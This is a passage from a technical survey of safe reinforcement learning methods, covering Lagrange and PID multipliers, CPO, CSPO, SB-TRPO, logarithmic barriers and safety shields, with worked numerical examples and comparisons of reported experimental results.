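The multiplier is still zero when the violation is largest. It reaches its maximum of 3 just as the cost falls to the budget, when the agent no longer needs a stronger penalty. The weight of 3 then pushes the cost down further, to 20. The multiplier can only fall while the cost is below the budget, and by the time it is low enough for the agent to pursue reward again, it may be too low to stop the cost from rising past 25 and restarting the cycle.

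Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use control theory to explain this behaviour in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. In one run, with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training.

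A larger step size makes the multiplier react sooner but also overshoot further. The proofs that such methods converge require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may then go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. These proofs therefore support a claim about the final policy and provide little evidence of safety during training.

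### Limiting each update instead

An algorithm could instead predict the cost of a new policy before adopting it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) proposed a method, CPO, that does this at each update. CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the budget.

The second condition defines a *trust region*. It is needed because the estimates come from data collected with the current policy, which may not show what states the agent would visit after a large change in behaviour. CPO measures the distance between policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities they give to each action. If the current cost is 20 and the budget is 25, the update may raise the estimated cost by at most 5. If the current cost is so high that no policy in the trust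 region meets the budget, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost most.

As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) summarises it, CPO bounds the worst-case violation and the worst-case loss of performance at each update. But the bound can be very loose. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, restate a standard result for methods of this kind. If $D$ is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, and $A$ is the most that a single action can change the expected cost, the estimate can be wrong by up to

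$$\frac{4\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $A=1$ and $D=0.01$, this is 396, which is too large to help enforce a budget of 25. An update small enough for a strong guarantee would hardly change the policy. Achiam and colleagues therefore chose the trust region as a practical approximation that allows larger steps.

Actual errors are much smaller than the bound, but they do occur. *CSPO* reports tests with a cost budget of 25, in which CPO finished with an average cost of 27 when a simulated car had to reach goals and 33 when it had to press buttons.

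CPO also had no clear advantage over the simpler method. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Stooke and colleagues report that in the accompanying comparison, algorithms with an ordinary multiplier performed at least as well as CPO. This result encouraged researchers to improve the multiplier, which is easier to implement than CPO.

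### A multiplier that reacts sooner

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the running sum, which turns the multiplier into a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, a standard device in engineering. If $e_k$ is the cost minus the budget at update $k$, the new multiplier is

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big\{0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big\}$$

The proportional term, with coefficient $K_P$, depends only on the current violation, so it acts immediately and disappears when the cost meets the budget. The derivative term, with coefficient $K_D$, depends on how fast the cost is changing, so it can act before a violation occurs. Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may cause instability.

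With the costs from the table, $K_I=K_P=0.1$ and no derivative term, the multiplier takes the values 4, 4, 3 and 2, compared with 2, 3, 3 and 2.5 under the ordinary update. It is twice as large after the first violation and is already falling when the cost reaches the budget. On the four-legged robot, the full controller damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

Later tests of the PID multiplier by other researchers gave mixed results. Tomilin and colleagues compared six algorithms on HASARD, six tasks built on the video game Doom where the agent sees only the screen. They combined both the ordinary and PID multipliers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that keeps each policy update small. The PID version consistently met the budgets, and among the algorithms that did, it most often earned the highest reward. In a task where the agent fires rockets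 at moving targets without harming bystanders, it earned 43 to the ordinary multiplier's 29, at a slightly lower cost. In *CSPO*'s tests, however, the PID version earned a return of 6.4 on a navigation task where the ordinary multiplier earned 21.8. A PID multiplier has three coefficients instead of one, and settings that work on one task may not suit another.

### Constraint-sensitive policy optimization

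Another weakness, identified in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon), is that a multiplier puts the same weight on the cost whether a small change to the policy would reduce it a lot or hardly at all. Where the cost is very sensitive to the policy's parameters, the correction overshoots, and where it is insensitive, recovery is slow.

Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO) estimates how far the policy's parameters $\theta$ have to move to bring the cost back within the budget. Let $g(\theta)$ be the estimated cost minus the budget. The distance is roughly $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$, where $\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ is the slope of $g$ in its steepest direction. When the cost exceeds the budget by 20, the distance is 2 if the slope is 10, and 10 if the slope is 2.

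Covering the whole distance at once would be too aggressive, because the estimates are noisy. CSPO aims to remove only a fraction $\alpha$ of the violation. It keeps the ordinary multiplier and subtracts a correction term from the objective:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,w\,\max\{0,\,g(\theta)\}^2,\qquad w=\frac{1}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The effect is to replace $\lambda$ by a larger multiplier during violations:

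$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,w\,\max\{0,\,g(\theta)\}$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and a violation of 20, the correction adds 0.06 to the multiplier if the slope is 10, and 1.5 if the slope is 2. In both cases, the correction alone is meant to lower the cost by 6, which is 30 per cent of the violation.

The correction is zero whenever the policy meets the budget, so it does not change which policies solve the constrained problem. The multiplier still enforces the budget, and the correction only speeds up the return to it. Belouadah and colleagues prove that an update reduces the cost once the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$. Below that threshold, the reward may outweigh the correction, so small violations can persist.

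They tested CSPO against eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25. Besides return and cost, they measured recovery in three ways. *Time to safety* is the number of epochs (rounds of 20,000 steps) that the average cost takes to fall back to the budget after a violation. *Reward preservation* is the return after recovery divided by the return before it. *Violation frequency* is the share of epochs over budget after the first 30 per cent of training. Each cell below gives the return, the cost and the time to safety. APPO, in the last column, combines a multiplier with a squared penalty but ignores the slope.

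| Task | CSPO | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 23.8; 23.7; 3.1 | 21.8; 22.0; 7.1 | 6.4; 25.1; 6.5 | 23.1; 24.3; 4.1 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 10.2; 24.4; 3.7 | 9.1; 24.1; 5.1 | 1.4; 24.0; 5.0 | 9.0; 25.2; 5.2 |
| Ant, limited speed | 3,232; 24.5; 5.2 | 3,134; 24.3; 14.0 | 3,190; 25.3; 8.9 | 2,961; 24.5; 4.6 |
| HalfCheetah, limited speed | 2,008; 15.5; 8.2 | 1,841; 24.6; 26.3 | 2,798; 24.2; 9.3 | 1,771; 23.1; 3.2 |
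| Hopper, limited speed | 1,692; 7.1; 2.3 | 607; 22.6; 20.7 | 1,579; 21.4; 9.5 | 1,230; 23.6; 3.0 |

On all four navigation tasks, CSPO earned the highest return of any method that stayed within the budget. It also earned more than EPO, which uses an adaptive penalty, on all nine tasks except HalfCheetah, where several methods beat it, including the PID multiplier. CSPO always recovered from violations faster than the ordinary multiplier, but APPO was faster still on Ant, HalfCheetah and a humanoid robot. Belouadah and colleagues attribute this to CSPO's caution where the slope is steep. On the humanoid, CSPO took 6.2 epochs to recover in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones. Reward preservation was close to 1 on most tasks, so the agent usually kept its reward while it recovered.

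Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. With the point robot, CSPO had 66 violations and the ordinary multiplier had 112 when the task was to reach goals, but when it was to press buttons, CSPO had 104 and the ordinary multiplier had 83. Some of the differences in return are also small for five runs per method, and on the first task in the table, the confidence intervals of CSPO and APPO overlap. The designer still has to choose $\alpha$, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.3 in navigation and 0.85 in locomotion. The method also needs good estimates of the slope, which are hard to get when costs are rare. Even a recovery time of 3.1 epochs means about 62,000 steps over budget, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot.

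### What an average budget permits

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 99 per cent of episodes and 2,500 in the other 1 per cent. Its expected cost is $0.01\times2{,}500=25$, so it meets a budget of 25, as does a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode. The multiplier, CPO and CSPO treat the two policies alike, even if a cost of 2,500 means a machine is destroyed.

The policy with rare disasters also gives a misleading signal during training. If each update uses 20 episodes, there is an 82 per cent chance that all of them have zero cost. The measured cost is then 0, and with a step size of 0.1 the multiplier falls by 2.5. If one of the 20 episodes is a disaster, the measured cost is 125 and the multiplier rises by 10. Most updates therefore reduce the weight on safety, although the true cost is exactly at the limit.

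Wagner and colleagues measured how agents use a positive budget. They recorded the *safety probability*, which is the share of episodes without any violation, and the *safe reward*, which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. When they raised CPO's budget from 0 to 15 on a swimming robot with a speed limit, the agent used the allowance to break the limit in almost every episode, and its safety probability fell from 99 to 0.1 per cent. On a task where a car must drive in circles without leaving a marked area, a zero budget had kept the agent safe largely by preventing it from learning the task. With a higher budget, the safety probability fell from 99 to 54 per cent, but the safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3.

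### What happens when the budget is zero

In theory, a zero budget removes the weakness of averages, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But the multiplier can then no longer fall, because each update adds the step size times the cost minus the budget, which is never negative. If the average cost stays at 0.5, a step size of 0.1 adds 0.05 at every update, or 50 after 1,000 updates. The multiplier does not come back down even if the agent then becomes perfectly safe. Wagner and colleagues note that the outcome therefore depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, because a small one can permit unsafe behaviour and a large one can make the agent permanently too cautious.

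Tomilin and colleagues observed extreme caution in the hard-constraint versions of the HASARD tasks, where a violation either ends the episode at a heavy cost or wipes out most of the agent's progress. In five of the six tasks, PPO with a multiplier earned rewards between 0.01 and 1.15, while plain PPO, which ignores costs, earned between 3.7 and 18.1. The agent with the multiplier had mostly learned to do nothing. It still wasn't perfectly safe, with an average cost of 12.5 in a task with lava, compared with 1,410 for plain PPO.

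The sixth task was different because caution was also the best way to earn reward. The agent had to climb down into a cave, and any damage from a fall ended the episode. The plain PPO agent jumped, earned 38 for the first part of the drop and died. The agent with the multiplier took the safe way down and earned 194, so the constraint helped it learn the task. Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a generous budget and reducing it to zero in stages, but they did not test this.

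CPO fails for a different reason, which Wagner and colleagues illustrate with a small example. An agent can enter a room or stay outside. In the room, one action earns a reward and another causes a failure. The best policy is to enter and always choose the rewarding action, so it never fails. At the start, though, the agent sometimes chooses the wrong action, so entering the room raises its expected cost. Because the policy exceeds its cost budget of zero, CPO updates it only to reduce cost as much as possible, and never makes entering more likely. The trust region also keeps the probability of the wrong action from reaching exactly zero, so the policy stays over budget and CPO never resumes optimizing reward. If the agent enters half the time at first, it can never earn more than half of the best safe return.

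Their own method, SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation), calculates how far the cost could fall within the trust region and requires each update to achieve only a fraction $\beta$ of that reduction. If the cost is 20 and could fall to 16, then with $\beta=0.75$ the new policy must have an estimated cost of 17 or less. The agent can use the remaining freedom to increase its reward. In the example with the room, it can learn to avoid the wrong action without having to stay outside. With $\beta=1$, the method behaves like CPO.

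Wagner and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and actions, the exact version of this update converges to the lowest achievable cost. If $\beta$ is below 1, it also converges to the best reward among the policies with that cost. The program they tested approximates the exact update by mixing a step that favours reward with one that favours safety. They compared it with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, giving the other methods a budget of zero. Each cell below gives the safe reward and the safety probability.

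| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO with a multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, drive in circles | 7.5; 99% | 7.5; 86% | 0.96; 99% |
| Point robot, push a box | 0.33; 79% | −0.29; 59% | −1.2; 77% |
| Car, push a box | 0.38; 71% | −0.13; 65% | −1.3; 93% |
| Point robot, reach goals | 1.6; 68% | 1.3; 47% | −1.3; 86% |
| Car, reach goals | 1.4; 66% | 1.2; 45% | −0.73; 82% |
| Hopper, limited speed | 860; 100% | 510; 58% | 880; 100% |
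| Swimmer, limited speed | 48; 98% | 18; 57% | −3.8; 99% |

SB-TRPO was at least as safe as CPO on three of the seven tasks and less safe on the other four, but CPO's safe reward was negative on five. In the circling task, CPO's updates were mostly at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the direction that would increase reward. This supports the explanation that CPO spends much of its time only reducing cost. Some other methods earned more than SB-TRPO but were less safe. For example, a different algorithm with a multiplier reached a safe reward of 11 on the circling task, with a safety probability of 81 per cent.

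The fraction $\beta$ is itself a weight on safety that the designer must choose. Values between 0.6 and 0.9 gave a nearly straight trade-off between safety and reward, and 0.75 worked reasonably well on every task. No value produced a hard constraint on the more difficult tasks. The point robot that had to reach goals still violated the constraint in 32 per cent of episodes, with an average cost of 18 over all episodes, or about 56 per unsafe episode. Wagner and colleagues blame noisy estimates and rare cost signals, which affect all the methods they tested. They assume training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting, and recommend separate safeguards once the policy is deployed.

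## What does a barrier term in the objective do?

A barrier term lowers the agent's objective more and more steeply as the expected cost of its policy approaches the budget. This penalty grows while the policy is still within budget, whereas a Lagrange multiplier starts to rise only after the policy has gone over. The agent gives up some return, and under certain conditions that loss has a simple upper bound. However, training has to start from a policy that already meets the budget, and the usual barrier limits only a policy's average cost.

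### From an infinite penalty to a logarithm

The ideal penalty would be zero for every policy within the budget and infinite for every policy outside it. The agent could then maximise return among the permitted policies, and no reward could offset a violation. Most learning algorithms cannot use such a penalty, because they improve a policy by following the slope of the objective. The ideal penalty is flat up to the limit and then jumps, so its slope does not indicate how close the limit is.

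A logarithm gives that warning. Let the *slack* be the budget minus the expected cost, $d-J_c(\pi)$. With the barrier's weight $\mu$ written as $1/t$, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big)$$

where $t$ is a positive number that the designer chooses (it no longer stands for time). A larger $t$ brings the term closer to the ideal penalty. At a slack of 0.05, for example, the term is −0.15 when $t=20$ and −0.06 when $t=50$.

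The slope of this objective is

$$\nabla J(\pi)-\frac{1}{t\,\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big)}\,\nabla J_c(\pi)$$

so the barrier acts like a Lagrange multiplier equal to $1/(t\times\text{slack})$. With $t=20$, the weight on cost is 0.01 at a slack of 5, 0.1 at a slack of 0.5 and 1 at a slack of 0.05. It depends only on the current slack, so it does not lag behind the cost.

Suppose that near the limit, each extra unit of cost earns 2 units of return. The agent accepts more cost until the weight reaches 2, which happens at a slack of 0.025. Stopping there gives up $2\times0.025=0.05$ units of return. If a unit of cost earned 10 units of return instead, the agent would stop at a slack of 0.005 and give up the same 0.05, which equals $1/t$.

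### Interior-point policy optimization

In optimisation, interior-point methods approach the best permitted solution from inside the permitted region. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zeng and Zhang, 2018) used a logarithmic barrier to limit the size of each policy update. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) applied the idea to safety costs in a method called interior-point policy optimization (IPO).

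In each iteration, the agent runs its current policy several times and records the rewards and costs. The algorithm uses these records to estimate the expected cost and how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the sum of PPO's objective and the barrier term. If there are several constraints, the barrier term includes one logarithm for each. IPO has no multiplier to update, and it avoids the second derivatives that make CPO complicated to implement.

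### The bound on lost return

For $m$ constraints, Liu and colleagues bound the loss by $m/t$. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy that maximises the barrier objective, and let $J_i$ and $d_i$ be the expected cost and budget of constraint $i$. At the maximum the slope is zero:

$$\nabla J(\pi_t)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\nabla J_i(\pi_t)=0,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{1}{t\,\big(d_i-J_i(\pi_t)\big)}$$

The Lagrangian with these fixed weights also has zero slope at $\pi_t$. If $\pi_t$ maximises it, the highest value that any policy can reach is

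$$J(\pi_t)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\big(d_i-J_i(\pi_t)\big)=J(\pi_t)+\frac{m}{t}$$

because each product in the sum equals $1/t$. For a policy that meets every budget, the Lagrangian is at least as high as the return, since the added terms cannot be negative. The best permitted return therefore exceeds $J(\pi_t)$ by at most $m/t$. With three constraints and $t=20$, the agent loses at most 0.15.

The bound requires a policy with positive slack on every constraint and an algorithm that finds the maximum. The derivation also assumes that the Lagrangian is at its maximum where its slope is zero. This is guaranteed in a concave problem, but problems with neural-network policies are not concave, and the slope can be zero at a lower peak. The theorem in *IPO* also concerns PPO's objective, which only approximates the return near the current policy.

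Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, proved a version for the return itself that does not assume concavity. Their bound is $m/t$ plus two terms. One depends on how well the chosen class of policies can represent good behaviour, and the other shrinks to zero as the slope of the barrier objective does. The proof requires the policy to stay random enough to keep exploring. Softmax policies, a common type that converts scores into probabilities, violate this condition as they become deterministic, so the designer has to keep their parameters bounded.

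### Where the barrier breaks down

The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so the barrier cannot guide a policy that is over budget. *CLARA*, a 2021 paper by Liu, Ding and colleagues on dividing up mobile network capacity, adds a preliminary phase to IPO. In this phase, the agent ignores reward and lowers its costs, one constraint at a time, until it meets every budget. It is over budget for much of that phase, so the method cannot make training safe from the first step. The barrier cannot be used with a budget of zero, because costs are never negative and so the slack is never positive.

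Even when the policy is within its budget, the algorithm can only estimate the slack from samples. Suppose the true slack is 0.05, the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 5, and each update uses 100 runs. The estimated slack then has a standard error of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate is negative 46 per cent of the time, even though the true slack is positive. With $t=20$, the true slack gives a weight of 1, but an estimate of 0.55 gives a weight of 0.09. An estimate of −0.45 gives a weight of −0.11, which would push the cost up.

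*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) replaces any slack estimate below a small positive number with that number. This keeps the estimate positive but doesn't remove the noise. The barrier's slope contains one noisy estimate divided by another, so it can be wrong on average even if both estimates are right on average. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse fourth power of the slack. Halving the slack can therefore require 16 times as many runs.

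A large $t$ reduces the loss of return but makes learning less stable. With $t=1{,}000$, the weight is only 0.1 at a slack of 0.01 and reaches 1 at a slack of 0.001, so an update of ordinary size can exceed the limit before the barrier has much effect. Zeng and Zhang note that the best policy becomes harder to find as the barrier's weight shrinks, and *CLARA* warns of large fluctuations near the limit. The algorithm in *CLARA* therefore starts with a small $t$ and multiplies it by a fixed factor each time the policy settles.

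### IPO's record in experiments

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, running each experiment ten times. In the first task, a simulated robot collected apples while avoiding bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per run on average. In the second, a robot had to circle without leaving a safe area, and in the third, a two-legged robot had to run without breaking a speed limit. On all three tasks, IPO ended with a higher return and a lower constraint cost than CPO, although CPO learned faster. After a search for good settings, the ordinary multiplier could match IPO on the apple task, but it varied more during training, and on the circling task it did worst of the three methods.

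With the bomb limit raised to 1, CPO finished with about 1 bomb per run, up from 0.8 for its untrained policy, while IPO finished with about 0.25. A barrier rewards extra slack even when the policy is well within the limit, whereas CPO's objective gives no reward for reducing the cost further once the policy meets the limit. But the limit was so loose that each method earned almost the same return as the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. Those algorithms differ, so the gap may come partly from PPO, which IPO builds on, and not only from the barrier.

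IPO also met two limits at once when the robot had to avoid bombs and mines, and it found an acceptable policy under moderate random disturbances to the robot's movements. Liu and colleagues considered $t$ easy to tune because a larger value gave both higher return and higher cost. A designer can therefore search for the largest $t$ that keeps the policy within the cost limit. But on a real machine, that search would involve trying some values that exceed the limit.

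Later results were less favourable. In *CLARA*, the task was to share 100 megabits per second among video, voice and low-latency services while limiting how much of the demand went unmet. The original IPO, with its fixed $t$, exceeded the limit in simulation, but a version with an increasing $t$ and an added layer that corrects individual allocations stayed within it.

### Keeping every policy within the budget

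Usmanova and colleagues addressed a gap in IPO, which is that a single update can jump past the barrier. Their method, LB-SGD, chooses the size of each update so that it uses up at most half of the remaining slack. If $\alpha$ is a cautious estimate of the slack, $\beta$ a cautious estimate of how fast the cost changes in the direction of the update, and $M$ a known limit on how quickly that rate can itself change, the parameters may move a distance of at most

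$$\frac{\alpha}{2\beta+\sqrt{\alpha M}}$$

With $\beta=10$ and $M=20$, the policy may move by up to 0.17 when the slack is 5, but only by up to 0.0024 when the slack is 0.05. These moves raise the cost by at most 1.9 and 0.024 respectively, so more than half the slack remains in both cases. The method may take even smaller steps where the barrier is steep.

With high probability, every policy that LB-SGD produces during training meets the limit on expected cost. The proof assumes that the designer has a safe starting policy and knows the limit $M$. It also assumes that whenever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change would move it away from all of them. Without this last condition, Ni and Kamgarpour show that the slack can become exponentially small as $t$ grows, and the number of samples needed to stay safe becomes extremely high.

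For general problems, Usmanova and colleagues proved only that LB-SGD approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the policy. Ni and Kamgarpour showed that in constrained Markov decision processes, under the conditions of their bound, the final policy is close to the best one. LB-SGD needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, apart from the error due to the policy class. The best comparable method without a safety guarantee during training needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about 64 times as many samples with LB-SGD and about 16 times as many with the other method. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration requires these extra samples or a better algorithm could need fewer.

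In the LB-SGD paper's test on a small grid, IPO also stayed within the budget throughout training, but only after its step size had been tuned by hand. LB-SGD calculated its step sizes from the samples. The main benefit of the guarantee is therefore avoiding manual tuning, which could itself cause violations.

Usmanova and colleagues ran a larger test on three Safety Gym robots, with a policy of about 588,400 parameters. They first trained each robot to reach a large goal area, which gave them a safe starting policy, and then shrank the area. LB-SGD kept the cost within the limit after the change. An augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty, exceeded the limit on all three robots because it had to learn a new multiplier, though it eventually earned slightly more reward. The proof does not cover this experiment, since the algorithm estimated costs with a learned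 model whose errors break the assumptions about noise. The result is still good evidence that a barrier can keep a safe policy safe when the task changes, but it does not show how to obtain the starting policy safely.

### A barrier on every state

All the barriers so far depend on a policy's average cost, so they barely penalize rare disasters that leave the average well below its limit. A designer can instead subtract a barrier from the reward at every step, so that each state close to a limit lowers the return.

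Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, did this for load shedding, in which a grid operator disconnects some customers to prevent a wider blackout. After a short circuit, voltages must recover to 80 per cent of their normal level within 0.33 seconds, 90 per cent within 0.5 seconds and 95 per cent within 1.5 seconds. The agent can cut up to 20 per cent of the demand at certain points in the grid, known as buses. Its ordinary reward falls with low voltages and with the amount of demand it cuts. Vu and colleagues subtract a further term,

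$$c\sum_i\frac{1}{\big(V_i-V_{\min}\big)^2}$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage at bus $i$ as a fraction of normal, $V_{\min}$ is the limit at that moment, and $c$ is a weight. With a limit of 0.95, the fraction is 400 at a voltage of 1.00 and 10,000 at 0.96.

The formula does not support their claim that the agent will almost surely never break the limits. They argue that training raises the expected reward, and crossing a limit would send it to minus infinity. But the fraction is infinite only exactly at the limit, and it has the same value at equal distances on either side, so a voltage of 0.94 also gives 10,000. A simulation that advances in small steps can jump over the limit. The limit can also move past the voltage. After 0.33 seconds, $V_{\min}$ rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so a voltage stuck at 0.75 changes from acceptable to unacceptable while the fraction stays at 400. The agent can then learn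 that the voltage is too low only from the ordinary reward.

The trained policy nevertheless did well on a simulated grid with 39 buses. After a fault lasting 0.15 seconds, three of the four monitored buses missed at least one recovery deadline when the same learning algorithm was used without the barrier. With the barrier, all four recovered in time, and the policy also did better after a fault at a bus not used in training. These tests measured the finished policy, not safety during training. They also do not show that a barrier is necessary, because in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), a version with a multiplier that doubled after any violation and otherwise halved also met the deadlines.

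### Soft or hard?

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) classifies barrier terms as soft constraints because their effectiveness depends on tuning. It still recommends barrier terms where safety requirements are strict, since they tend to make an agent overly cautious.

Calling the barrier a soft constraint is accurate in practice, though the mathematics is stricter. With exact values, no finite reward can compensate for a logarithmic term equal to minus infinity, so the best policy always meets the budget. Under its assumptions, LB-SGD extends this guarantee with high probability to every policy during training, but it still limits only an average. A barrier on each state would be closer to a hard constraint if it were infinite everywhere beyond the limit, but the agent would still discover the penalty only after taking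 the unsafe action, whereas a control barrier function tests each action beforehand.

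## How does a known model keep exploration safe?

A model lets a designer predict where an action would lead before the agent takes it. A safety filter makes this prediction at every step and changes any action that might leave the system unable to avoid failure. If the model covers everything the real system can do, the agent never fails, even at the start of training, when it acts almost at random. However, the computation needed to build the filter can be impractical for a system with many variables, and some systems have no suitable model.

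### Why checking the next state is not enough

Suppose the car is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 8 metres per second. It can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and chooses a new action every half second. If it keeps its speed, it will be 6 metres from the wall after one step and 2 metres after two. A filter that only checks whether the next state is a collision accepts both steps. It must then reject every action, because even full braking carries the car another 3.4 metres in the next half second.

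The first step was already a mistake, because the car needs 6.4 metres to stop at 8 metres per second and had only 6 metres left after that step.

The filter should instead check whether the next state lies in a safe set. For the car, this means that the distance left is at least the stopping distance. The difference between them is the margin,

$$m(x,v)=x-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

which is the earlier function $h$ with its sign reversed. The margin is now $10-6.4=3.6$ metres. Keeping the same speed would make it $6-6.4=-0.4$ metres, so the filter rejects that action. Braking at a rate $a$ for half a second would make the margin

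$$-0.4+0.925\,a-0.025\,a^2$$

which is zero when $a$ is about 0.44. Less than a tenth of the car's braking power is therefore enough for this step. The filter does not have to stop the car yet, as long as the car can still stop later.

### The induction argument

Let $\varphi(s,a)=1$ if every state that could follow action $a$ in state $s$ lies in the safe set, and $\varphi(s,a)=0$ otherwise. An action with $\varphi=1$ is *verified*. By definition, each state in the safe set has at least one verified action.

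An agent that starts in the safe set and takes only verified actions never fails. Every state in the safe set has a verified action, which takes the agent to another state in the set. The agent therefore never leaves the set, which contains no failure states. Krasowski and colleagues give this argument as the common basis of all provably safe methods.

The argument does not depend on the reward, the policy or the learning algorithm, so it applies at every step of training, including the first. For the same reason, it does not show that the agent learns to be safe. The filter has to stay in place after training, because the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions.

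The proof requires both a model that covers every possible disturbance and sensors that measure the state to within known error limits. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a designer would therefore have to verify a self-driving car's perception system as well as its filter. Other people also make safety hard to guarantee, since a parked car cannot stop another driver from hitting it. In such cases, designers often weaken the requirement to exclude unavoidable collisions that others cause.

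### Replacement, projection and masking

A filter can deal with an unverified action in three ways, which also affect learning differently. *Replacement* executes the agent's action $a$ if it is verified and a substitute $\psi(s)$ if it is not:

$$a_{\text{executed}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\varphi(s,a)=1\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The filter can take the substitute action from a backup policy, which for the car is full braking at 5 metres per second squared. It can also pick at random among the verified actions, here any braking rate between 0.44 and 5, but it must then compute the whole set of verified actions. When there is too little time for that, the backup policy is the only feasible option because it supplies one action directly.

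*Projection* executes the verified action closest to the one that the agent proposed:

$$a_{\text{executed}}=\arg\min_{\hat a}\;\text{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

If the agent proposes to keep its speed, projection changes the action to braking at 0.44. This interferes less than full braking, but it requires a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for braking rates but not for actions like "change lane" and "sound the horn". The filter must also solve an optimisation problem at every step. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left the solver with no solution even though a safe action existed. A designer then needs a fallback, such as the solution from an earlier step or a backup policy.

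*Masking* removes unverified actions before the agent chooses. For a finite list of actions, the agent's probabilities become

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

Suppose the agent would keep its speed with probability 0.5, brake at 2 with probability 0.3 and brake fully with probability 0.2. The mask removes the first option and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The filter must check every action on the list, so the work grows in proportion to its length.

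Masking is much harder when actions vary continuously. Krasowski and colleagues proposed rescaling the agent's full range of actions to fit the verified range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the car can brake at any rate from 0 to 5, the largest range that meets this requirement here is 0.44 to 4.56, which excludes the hardest braking. In a state where only full braking is safe, no range meets it. Krasowski and colleagues know of no efficient method that handles verified sets of any shape.

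### Shields built from rules and a finite model

All three interventions rely on $\varphi$, and there are several ways to obtain it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes it in advance from a list of rules and a simplified model with finitely many states, and calls the resulting filter a shield.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and has to learn how to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One of them is

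$$G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{closed})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{closed}\wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big)$$

where $G$ means "at every step" and each $X$ moves one step, here one second, into the future. If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps.

The designer needs only limits on the tank's behaviour, not an exact model. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The algorithm combines these limits with the rules into a game with 602 states. An opponent chooses how the water level changes within the limits, and the controller chooses the valve setting. The algorithm marks every state that breaks a rule as lost. It then also marks as lost every state from which the opponent can force the controller into a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form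 the safe set.

The shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flows out. It also keeps an open valve from closing until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can reopen.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield enforces the rules in any environment that stays within the model's limits. They also prove that it blocks no more than necessary. For every blocked action, some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far would give that action a real chance of breaking a rule later, whatever the agent did next. What counts as necessary depends on the model. If the designer knew that the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the shield could let the valve open at higher levels.

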